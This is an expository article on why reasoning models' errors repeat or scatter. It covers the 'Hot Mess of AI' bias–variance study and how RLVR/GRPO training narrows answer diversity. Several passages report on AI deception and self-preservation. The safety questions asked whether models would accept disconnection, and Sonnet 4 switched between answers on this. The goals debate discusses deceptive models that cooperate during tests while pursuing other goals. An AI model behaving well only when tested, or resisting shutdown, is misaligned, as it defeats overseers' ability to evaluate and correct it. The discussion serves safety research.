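Comparing runs of the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for problems that arise within a particular run. A run that starts with a bad method may go on for thousands of extra tokens before the mistake becomes apparent, and may still fail, so the early mistake can cause both the extra length and the wrong answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when the first step of a trace pointed to a wrong answer, the final answer was usually wrong too.

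The content of the extra text also matters. *Know When to Stop* (2026) analysed 960 traces by a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on AIME 2024 and found that accuracy fell steadily with length. That result mixes easy and hard problems, but among traces of similar length, the wrong ones still contained more recalculation and self-contradiction. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, examined 6,000 AIME traces by Qwen3-8B. An isolated early correction was often compatible with a right answer, while wrong traces more often had serious reversals that continued and clustered late.

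Feng and colleagues tested the effect of content directly. Using a language model, they marked the branches of reasoning that a trace had tried and abandoned. They then took 80 wrong traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120b, cut each one just after an abandoned branch, and generated eight continuations. They did the same after deleting the branch, and again after replacing it with a short summary. The figures are the percentages of continuations that reached the right answer:

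| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch summarised | Branch deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7 | 22.6 | 23.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1 | 29.5 | 36.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5 | 25.2 | 27.3 |

An abandoned branch seems to keep influencing the reasoning after the model rejects it. In three of the four rows, replacing the branch with a summary achieved most of the gain from deleting it, which suggests that the branch's detailed text caused the harm. For the first branch in gpt-oss-120b, the summary helped very little, so even a brief mention of the failed idea may have been enough to mislead the model. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the harm, because a short summary should then have worked almost as well as deletion in every case.

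The experiment probably overstates the effect because all of the traces had ended in wrong answers. Removing any part of such a trace lets the model try again, and some of the new attempts will succeed. Deleting an equally long stretch that the model had not abandoned would show how much of the gain comes from trying again. Repeating the experiment on traces that ended in correct answers would show whether a failed attempt sometimes helps, for instance by ruling out a method that the model would otherwise try later.

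## Whether wrong answers repeat or scatter

When one run gets a question wrong, the next may repeat the wrong answer, give a different wrong answer or get it right. Random slips should mostly lead to different wrong answers, while a mistaken method or a false belief should often lead to the same one. The bias–variance decomposition, a standard statistical tool, splits a model's error into a part that its runs share and a part that differs from run to run.

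### Splitting the error of repeated runs

The split is easiest to follow with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a run's answer and the correct answer. The run's answer is a list f with a 1 for the option it chose and a 0 for every other option (a one-hot answer), and the correct answer y has the same form. A correct run scores 0, and a wrong run scores 2 because the lists differ by 1 at both the chosen option and the correct one.

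Let f̄ be the average of these lists over all runs, which is the same as the answer distribution. The difference y − f then equals (y − f̄) + (f̄ − f). Squaring this sum produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because the runs' deviations from their own average cancel out. What remains is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

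Suppose six of ten runs give the correct answer, A, and four give B. The average error is 0.4 × 2, or 0.80. The average answer is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the bias is 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. An A run differs from the average by 0.32 and a B run by 0.6² + 0.6², or 0.72, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72, or 0.48. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, here 0.48/0.80, or 0.6.

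That figure is also the share of correct runs, and the two match whenever all the wrong runs give the same answer. With one-hot answers, the variance equals the disagreement rate, so if a share p of runs is correct, the variance is 2p(1 − p) and the error is 2(1 − p). Their ratio, the error-incoherence, is therefore p. If the model improves from six correct runs in ten to nine, its error falls from 0.80 to 0.20, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

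With several wrong answers, the ratio also depends on C, the chance that two wrong runs match:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=p+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)(1-C).$$

Error-incoherence is the chance that rerunning a question after a wrong answer gives the right answer, plus half the chance that it gives a different wrong answer. If the four wrong runs in the example had given four different answers, error-incoherence would have been 0.75. On a question that the model never gets right, it cannot exceed 0.5, even if every run gives a new wrong answer. It therefore depends more on how often other runs succeed than on whether the wrong answers match.

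To calculate error-incoherence for a set of questions, researchers divide the total variance by the total error, so the questions with the most errors count most. The ratio can therefore fall when a model improves. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time on each of nine questions and always gives the same wrong answer to a tenth question. Its error-incoherence is 0.47. If its success rate on the nine rises to 99 per cent, nearly all the remaining error comes from the tenth question, and the ratio falls to 0.08.

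### How *The Hot Mess of AI* measured it

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this ratio in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask how advanced AI systems will fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal its developers did not intend, which would appear as bias, or it might be a "hot mess" that fails differently each time, which would appear as variance. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family up to 32 billion parameters, all with reasoning on.

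The tasks were GPQA, 5,700 questions from MMLU, SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues that a model must fix), and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question.

On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers drew the 30 samples from ten versions of the prompt, with three samples each. Each version began with a different set of a few example questions, so the variance on these two tests includes the effect of changing the prompt. On SWE-bench and the safety questions, they repeated the same prompt.

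In the main results, Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models gave a probability for each option instead of choosing a single letter, so their answers could express uncertainty. If every run in the earlier example had reported 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, the error would have been 0.32, all of it bias. The remaining variance therefore means that different runs reported different probabilities. This counts against the idea that the spread comes from an unsettled belief that is reported the same way every time, although a probability stated after reasoning may reflect only that one trace.

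The paper's main figures use a related split based on KL divergence. It replaces the ordinary average with a geometric one and assigns a probability of one in a trillion to any option a run did not choose. For the six A's and four B's, the geometric average gives A more than 99 per cent, which leaves almost no bias and an error-incoherence of nearly 1 instead of 0.6. This matters most for Qwen3, which answered with letters. Hägele and colleagues report the same overall trends with both splits, but values from one split are not comparable with values from the other.

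### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The researchers sorted questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, divided them into equal groups and calculated the error-incoherence of each group. On GPQA, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model. Its level and slope were almost identical for all sizes of Qwen3, even though the larger models were more accurate.

The SWE-bench experiment sorted tasks by the number of actions the model took and scored each run by which of a task's automatic tests its code passed. Because a test can only be passed or failed, error-incoherence here is the chance that another run would pass a test that one run failed, averaged over failures. This chance rose with the number of actions for all the models, most steeply for o3-mini, which also started from the lowest level.

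The evidence from the safety questions is weaker. The multiple-choice results varied between question sets, and the paper shows only the sets with a noticeable trend. The open-ended versions had no correct answer from which to measure bias, so the researchers converted the answers into vectors and measured how widely they spread. The spread mostly grew with reasoning length, but it can reflect differences in wording as well as changes of position. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected in almost every sample, but the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

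Imran, in a comment on the work, called the link between longer reasoning and inconsistent errors "trivially obvious" because harder tasks produce more mistakes. This assumes that all mistakes are variance, but a mistake that recurs in every run is bias. A model that always gets 90 questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to another ten has 90 per cent accuracy and an error-incoherence of 0. A model that gets each of 100 two-option questions right 60 per cent of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.6. Errors could have become more or less consistent on harder questions, so the result is informative. But it doesn't show that the additional reasoning caused the inconsistency, because models also reason longer on harder questions.

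### Long and short runs of one question

To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although average accuracy was similar in both halves. Splitting the SWE-bench runs at the median number of actions gave the same pattern.

Error-incoherence can differ between short and long runs even when accuracy is the same. Suppose a model answers two questions. Its short runs always get the first right and always give the same wrong answer to the second, while its long runs get each right half the time. Accuracy is 50 per cent in both cases, because the long runs lose as many correct answers on the first question as they gain on the second. Error-incoherence is 0 for the short runs and 0.5 for the long ones.

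The wider range of answers from long runs could reflect distinct lines of reasoning instead of accumulating noise. On a given question, a short argument may support only one option, while longer arguments can make several seem plausible. The range would then come from the question, whichever model was answering. A long run would still be a useful sign that another run might give a different answer, but its length would not be the cause.

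Another problem with the GPQA comparison is that the set of example questions in the prompt could affect both the length of the reasoning and the answer. Repeating the split with one fixed prompt would rule this out. SWE-bench already has a fixed prompt, but runs that reached a limit of 250 messages or one hour counted as if the model had changed nothing. If such runs were common in the longer half, some of the variance there came from hitting these limits.

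Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, raised accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length alone made errors inconsistent, larger budgets should have raised error-incoherence. Accuracy followed a similar pattern, in that unusually long runs often did worse even when a larger budget helped. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets give models more chance to backtrack and correct errors, but their attempt to test the role of backtracking in Qwen3 was inconclusive. How often the model wrote "Wait" had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and the two rose together on MMLU. They also found that averaging several answers lowered error-incoherence.

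### Whether larger models fail less consistently

The effect of model size varied. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes within each group. On the easiest questions, error-incoherence fell as models grew. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Error-incoherence also rose with size on the hardest MMLU questions for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

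A rise in error-incoherence on hard questions can be a sign of partial progress. Suppose a smaller model answers a question with one wrong alternative correctly 20 per cent of the time, and a larger model does so 50 per cent of the time. Bias falls from 1.28 to 0.50, variance rises from 0.32 to 0.50, and error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The smaller model is more consistent only because it gives the same wrong answer more often. On easy questions, a large model makes few errors, and these may be concentrated on questions that it always gets wrong. Some of those questions could have wrong answers in the key, although the analysis assumes that none do. A model that always gave the right answer to such a question would be marked wrong every time, which would count as bias.

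The paper offers two more pieces of evidence that capable systems are less coherent, but neither concerns repeated runs of a reasoning model. In one, the researchers trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. These models always chose the most probable token, so the variance came from different starting points, not random sampling. In the other, a survey, five people ranked AI models, animals, humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

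### The dispute over goals

The paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, disputes this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. One objection is that the ratio used to measure incoherence doesn't show how large the variance or the bias is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" while making hardly any errors, and RobertM sees no reason why this would rule out harmful goals. A broken model that always gives the same answer would also count as perfectly coherent.

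Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepted the point about the broken model but said that the first case would be a much better position. Sohl-Dickstein argued that if such a model pursued a goal its training had not rewarded, the goal would differ between instances and over time. But inconsistent answers to science questions do not show that a model's goals are inconsistent, because a model with a stable goal can still make scattered mistakes in arithmetic or code. A low ratio would not show that a model has a goal either, since a model can repeat an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

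RobertM similarly distinguished bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by what a system tends to pursue. The small models that imitated a mathematical procedure failed for lack of ability, so in RobertM's view their bias is almost no evidence about misaligned goals. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction unclear because a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency, and defended the experiment by arguing that trends in small systems have often extended to large ones.

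They also disagreed about deceptive models, which behave well during tests so they can pursue another goal later. RobertM wrote that the paper "basically assumes away" this possibility. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive model would consistently produce an outcome its developers did not want, and so would show high bias. This is true only if the measurements include occasions when the model acts on its goal. If it cooperates throughout the tests, its errors on them could be as scattered as any other model's.

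In a comment on the same post, David Johnston gave a better reason to connect the ratio with goals. A highly competent system with the wrong objective should be able to achieve it and should usually fail in the same way, so high variance is some evidence that a system is not of this kind. But Johnston thought a well-calibrated summary would be that the results are "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI. Another commenter noted that varying one's choices is sometimes the best strategy, as in many games, and that this would count as incoherence under the ratio.

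Outside the forum, Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objected to basing regulation on the results. Kinne, whose company is developing a way to detect gradual departures from the truth, argues that a model can stay consistent while its answers drift away from reality. Such drift would show up in the bias term wherever there is a reliable answer key. The objection is stronger for open-ended work, where there is no fixed answer to compare with.

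Hägele and colleagues revised some of the claims in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The abstract listed by ICLR refers to "incoherence". In their first reply to RobertM, they conceded that this term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In their updated blog post, they describe the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent and call the result for long tasks their most robust finding.

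Despite the criticism, the experiments show that longer reasoning correlates with less consistent errors in the models and tasks tested. They also support the more modest claim that larger models do not reliably have lower error-incoherence. The experiments do not establish that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, and they provide very little evidence about goals. They also leave open whether the runs differ because of slips, different methods or an unsettled belief.

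### Whether the wrong runs match each other

Looking only at wrong runs removes the effect of the correct ones on the ratio. Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off measured C, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. The figures below are percentages, averaged over problems with at least two wrong runs out of eight:

| Test | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
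|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38 | 51 | 30 | 49 |
| AIME | 14 | 26 | 10 | 19 |
| AMC | 22 | 25 | 16 | 59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65 | 77 | 61 | 74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 60 | 75 | 59 | 77 |

Whether wrong answers repeat or scatter depends on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, even the model without reasoning repeated its errors far more often than the one-third of the time expected if they were spread evenly across the three wrong options. On AIME, which is not multiple-choice, most pairs of wrong answers differed even with reasoning on. Those runs may still have used the same method, because two runs can share a mistaken method and then slip at different points.

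The model made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the problems it still got wrong might have been ones with an especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi checked this by keeping only problems on which both modes produced at least two errors. The match rate was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 12 percentage points. The check excluded the 32B model on AMC, which shows by far the largest increase in the table, because it had only seven suitable problems. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, so the main evidence is that all nine are increases.

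This does not contradict the finding that error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. One study switched reasoning on or off, and the other compared longer with shorter reasoning. The match rate among wrong runs and error-incoherence can also rise together. Suppose reasoning raises the share of correct runs from 40 to 70 per cent and the match rate among wrong runs from 60 to 75 per cent. By the formula above, error-incoherence rises from 0.52 to 0.74 because a wrong run is more likely to be followed by a right one, even though the wrong answers are more alike.

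Models without long reasoning also repeat some errors from run to run. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared models from 1 to 72 billion parameters and separated questions on which every sample gave the same wrong answer from those with mixed errors. On a set of science questions, mixed errors became much rarer as the models grew, while fully repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. The larger models' errors were therefore more consistent, which fits the fall in error-incoherence that Hägele and colleagues found on easy questions.

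Misleading information can produce repeated errors too. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam in five rounds. Adding an irrelevant but misleading passage lowered the share of correct answers from 62 to 49 per cent, but the paper reports that the answers remained consistent between rounds. Scattered errors would have made the answers less consistent, so the passage probably led many runs to the same mistake.

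*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, makes the stronger claim that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs. It asked models each question twice, with a different version of the documents each time. The second answer was wrong more often after a wrong first answer than after a right one, by a ratio that ranged from 3.0 for a Mistral model to 10.7 for a Gemini model. However, differences in difficulty between questions can produce ratios this high on their own. A model that always gets 90 questions right and has a random 50% chance of getting each of another ten right would have a ratio of 19 without any false beliefs. The ratio also counts a second wrong answer even if it differs from the first.

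Comparing the steps that lead to failure gives more direct evidence. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) measured how closely AI agents followed the sequence of tools that successful runs typically used. Adherence varied least between runs on tasks that an agent always completed, more on tasks it always failed, and most on tasks with mixed results. The paper attributes the intermediate variation on failed tasks to agents consistently taking a wrong path. On the mixed tasks, runs drifted away from the usual sequence gradually instead of failing through one early mistake. Even in the same model, repeated failures may therefore come from a stable wrong approach, and occasional failures from an accumulation of random choices.

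## How reinforcement learning narrows the spread of answers

Most reasoning models have been trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which raises the probability of runs whose final answer passes an automatic check. After this training, repeated runs usually agree more often. Some of the added agreement comes from the model making fewer mistakes, but some can come from it losing alternative ways to solve a problem. If the reward is unreliable, the model can also learn to give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

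### One training update

Many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each training problem, the model writes a group of runs, often 8 or 16. An automatic check gives each run a reward R of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO then scores each run against the rest of its group. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, write this score, called the advantage, as

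$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R+\epsilon},$$

where R̄ is the group's average reward, σ_R is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight runs are correct, each correct run has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong run −0.58. If six are correct, the figures are 0.58 and −1.73.

Every token in a run receives that run's advantage (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*). Training then adjusts the model's weights to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely, within limits on how far one update can go. A correct run's false starts therefore gain probability along with its good steps. If all eight runs are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

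### The ideal result of training

Some versions of this training subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the model before RLVR. If π₀(y) is the base model's probability of writing run y and π(y) is the trained model's, the training objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The setting β controls the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that condition and sets the derivative for each run to zero:

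$$R(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

Solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

The ideal trained model multiplies the probability of each run by exp(R/β), then rescales so that the total is 1.

Suppose the base model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2. With β at 0.5, the correct answer's probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.39, and the wrong ones stay as they are. After rescaling, the three probabilities are about 0.83, 0.11 and 0.06. The disagreement rate falls from 0.64 to about 0.29. The two wrong answers keep their two-to-one ratio, so two runs that are both wrong are as likely to match as before.

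Two correct approaches (underlying methods of solution) also keep their ratio. If the base model solves the problem by algebra with probability 0.3 and by geometry with probability 0.1, these probabilities become 0.62 and 0.21 after training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β goes to 0, the ideal model converges to the base model with its wrong runs filtered out. Even in this limit, any two correct runs keep their relative odds. If a model loses geometry but keeps algebra, the cause must be something the ideal model leaves out.

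### How training can lose a correct approach

One possible cause is that some training recipes drop a penalty. Dymetman points out that without it, a model that always writes the same correct run scores as well as one that keeps every correct approach. The objective therefore doesn't reward variety.

A weak penalty may also fail to preserve the spread of answers, because a real model may be unable to match the ideal distribution exactly. Dymetman gives an example with three correct outputs, which have base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones at 0.25 each. One candidate model keeps almost the ideal mix of correct outputs and is right 93 per cent of the time. Another is right 98 per cent of the time, but puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single correct output, leaving about 10 per cent for the other two. Once the penalty weight β falls below about 0.06, the second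 model scores better on the objective.

Small groups can also miss a rare approach. Let μ be the chance that a run is correct and τ the chance that it is correct and uses the rare approach. Plyusov and colleagues show that a group of N runs produces an update without containing the rare approach with probability

$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N.$$

A group of runs can update the model without including a rare approach. This happens when no run uses the approach and the group contains both correct and wrong answers, since groups that are all correct or all wrong produce no update. If half of all runs are correct and 5 per cent use the rare approach, the probability is 45 per cent for groups of 2, 66 per cent for groups of 8 and 19 per cent for groups of 32. The risk is highest for intermediate group sizes because groups of 2 often produce no update and groups of 32 usually include the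 rare approach.

When a group contains only the common approach, making it more likely can take probability from the rare one. The rare approach will appear in some later groups and gain from them, but these gains don't restore the balance. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show this for a simplified model that has one adjustable score for each outcome. When it is trained without a penalty, the odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

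$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

where a is an outcome's reward minus the average reward. In the example above, the average reward is 0.4 at the start, so algebra and geometry both have an a of 0.6. The right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.12. Algebra pulls ahead of geometry, even with equal rewards and no sampling noise, simply because it is more common.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse onto a small set of outcomes inevitable. But when rewards are equal, the drift slows as the model improves, because *a* shrinks towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. If training stops at a reasonable point, the model could still use both approaches.

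One proposed remedy is to divide each reward by how often that outcome occurs in the group. On a grid task with four equally good destinations, GRPO concentrated on one, while the corrected version reached all four. The correction is harder to apply to solution methods in mathematics, because an algebraic solution and a geometric one can reach the same final answer, and the software would need a way to tell them apart.

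### Pass@k and the dispute over base models

Researchers often look for lost solutions with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs is correct. If each run solves a question with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A trained model can have a higher pass@k than its base model at k = 1 but a lower one at large k. Suppose a base model solves one question in 30 per cent of runs and another in 5 per cent, while the trained model solves the first in 90 per cent and never solves the second. Average pass@1 is 17.5 per cent for the base model and 45 per cent for the trained one. At k = 10, the averages are 69 per cent for the base model and 50 per cent for the trained one, and at k = 100 they are 99.7 and 50 per cent. The trained model may give the same wrong answer to the second question in every run.

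Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a dispute over such reversals with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@k at small k, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark, usually once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

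After training, more questions had success rates near 100 per cent and fewer had rates of 10 or 20 per cent, but more also had a rate of zero. The base model could also solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR mainly makes existing solutions easier to sample and does not create new ones.

A base model could outscore its trained version through lucky guesses when k, the number of answers sampled per question, is large. A check of the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions found at least one valid trace from the base model for 24 of 25 questions, and from the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore explains little of the result on that test. The evidence that the base model could have written the trained model's reasoning is weaker because that comparison used only two problems.

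A fall in pass@k doesn't prove that a model has lost alternative ways to solve a problem. Plyusov and colleagues trained models on mazes where only one sequence of moves counted as correct, and pass@k still fell during training because the models were losing the only solution to some mazes.

### Replies and counter-evidence

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a lower overall pass@k can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem in one of eight runs on average, pass@256 is already practically 100 per cent, so further training on that problem cannot raise it but can still concentrate the model's runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). The share of problems with at least seven correct runs out of eight rose from 16.0 to 64.3 per cent. Between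 epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

After reinforcement learning, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it no longer solved a larger number that the base model had solved at least once. On their own, the new successes are weak evidence of new abilities, because a model with a true success rate of 0.2 per cent on a problem has a 60 per cent chance of failing all 256 attempts.

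Chen and colleagues found stronger support in an experiment that updated the model only on problems where all eight runs were wrong. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO compares the runs in a group with one another, so it provides no training signal when all of them are wrong. This version skipped the comparison and gave each wrong run a reward of −1. That made the sampled wrong runs less likely, which left more probability for all other runs.

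Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a training method that gives most weight to problems with few or no correct runs. On AIME 2025, pass@256 was 53.3 per cent for the base model (16 of 30 problems solved), 46.7 per cent after GRPO (14 solved) and 63.3 per cent after the new method (19 solved). On the other three benchmarks, the new method matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point, so the evidence that it prevents losses is stronger than the evidence that it adds abilities.

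Group size also affects the comparison. Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several group sizes and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
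| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

Training with groups of 2 more than tripled pass@1 and still beat the base model at k = 256. The largest loss came with groups of 8, a common choice. This fits the prediction that medium-sized groups carry the most risk, although the sweep covers only one model. On tasks unlike the training problems, the base model scored 70.7 per cent at k = 256, higher than every trained version in the table.

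F-GRPO multiplies each advantage by (1 − X/N)^γ, where X is the number of correct runs in a group of N. With γ at 0.5, a group with seven correct runs out of eight has a weight of 0.35, and a group with one correct run out of eight has 0.94. The model therefore learns less from problems it already solves reliably. In the table, this recovered most of the drop caused by using groups of 8, without more runs.

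The evidence on the KL penalty conflicts. Yue and colleagues found that a small penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128. Plyusov and colleagues found that a penalty raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 72.0 per cent and barely changed pass@1. The two teams trained on different problems, so the effect may depend on the training data.

Another argument, described in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), is that RLVR needs more time and unfamiliar problems to produce new abilities. The survey also cites a formal argument that this kind of training cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. In practice, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so progress depends on whether training ever samples a correct run. The late losses that Chen and colleagues found don't show whether longer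 training on unfamiliar problems would produce new abilities, because their model spent 20 epochs on the same problems.

Other training methods can raise accuracy with less narrowing. Ba and colleagues tested evolution strategies, which make many randomly altered copies of a model, score each copy's answers and move the model's weights towards the better copies. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested each on six tasks. GRPO left both pass@16 and pass@32 below the base model in 15 of the 18 comparisons. For Llama-3.2-3B, the averages over the six tasks were:

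| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 45.9% | 80.4% |

Evolution strategies raised pass@1 less, and lowered it slightly for the largest of the three models. Ba and colleagues also tested one 1.5-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length and had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. GRPO raised this model's average pass@1 on four mathematics tests from 47.7 to 52.9 per cent and pass@32 from 77.4 to 78.0 per cent, so GRPO does not always narrow a model's coverage, at least up to 32 runs.

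Training can also target pass@k directly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) starts from a score that credits a run only for improving on the best of k − 1 others. With right-or-wrong rewards, a correct run's expected credit is (1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. For k = 4, that is 0.73 on a problem the model solves 10 per cent of the time and 0.125 on one it solves half the time. The paper's refinement of this score improved pass@256 by 5.2 per cent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with an earlier method that also trains for pass@k.

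### Token choices, answers and approaches

Developers often track narrowing through token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. Under GRPO it often falls sharply, which researchers call entropy collapse. Ba and colleagues give an approximate rule for the change in entropy H at one position:

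$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ln p_a,\;p_aA_a).$$

Here p_a is the probability of token a, A_a is its advantage, and η is the size of the update. If tokens that are already likely tend to have positive advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

Token entropy, the spread of answers and the spread of approaches are different quantities. If every run uses the same approach and reaches the same answer in different words, token entropy can be high even though the disagreement rate is 0. Conversely, suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens, of which 999 are certain and one is an even choice between two tokens that lead to different answers. Average token entropy is only 0.0007 nats, but the disagreement rate is 0.5. If half the runs use algebra and half use geometry, but all reach the same answer, the runs differ in approach but not in answer.

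Yu, Li and Wu (2026) separate several of these quantities in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. If Y is a complete run and p₊ and p₋ are the chances of a correct and a wrong answer, the total uncertainty over runs is

$$H(Y)=H(\text{right or wrong})+p_+H(Y\mid\text{right})+p_-H(Y\mid\text{wrong}).$$

The first term is 0 if the model is always right or always wrong. It is related to the disagreement rate but treats all wrong answers as the same. Yu and colleagues further divide the uncertainty among correct runs into differences between approaches and differences in how runs carry out the same approach. Total uncertainty can therefore fall because the model makes fewer errors, uses more uniform wording or stops using a correct approach.

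Researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six RLVR methods and found that token entropy was a poor guide to accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark still rose from 36.0 to 71.0 per cent with greedy decoding, while its pass@64 fell from 94.8 to 89.6 per cent. For the smaller model, the method with the best average accuracy finished with one of the lowest entropies.

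Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong runs on the same questions and found that wrong runs generally had higher token entropy, with a clear difference in 10 of 12 models. Average entropy can therefore fall because fewer runs fail. But every trained model for which they report the variety of correct approaches had lost some of it. The study used one model family and one training run per method, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

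Yue and colleagues also tested whether lower entropy explains the loss at large k by raising a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy does not fully explain the loss.

### Why hard questions still divide runs

RLVR has little effect on problems that the model almost never solves. If 1 per cent of runs are correct, a group of eight has a 92 per cent chance of containing no correct run, and standard GRPO then makes no update. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the model most needs new ways of reasoning on these problems. The base model's spread of answers on them can largely remain after training.

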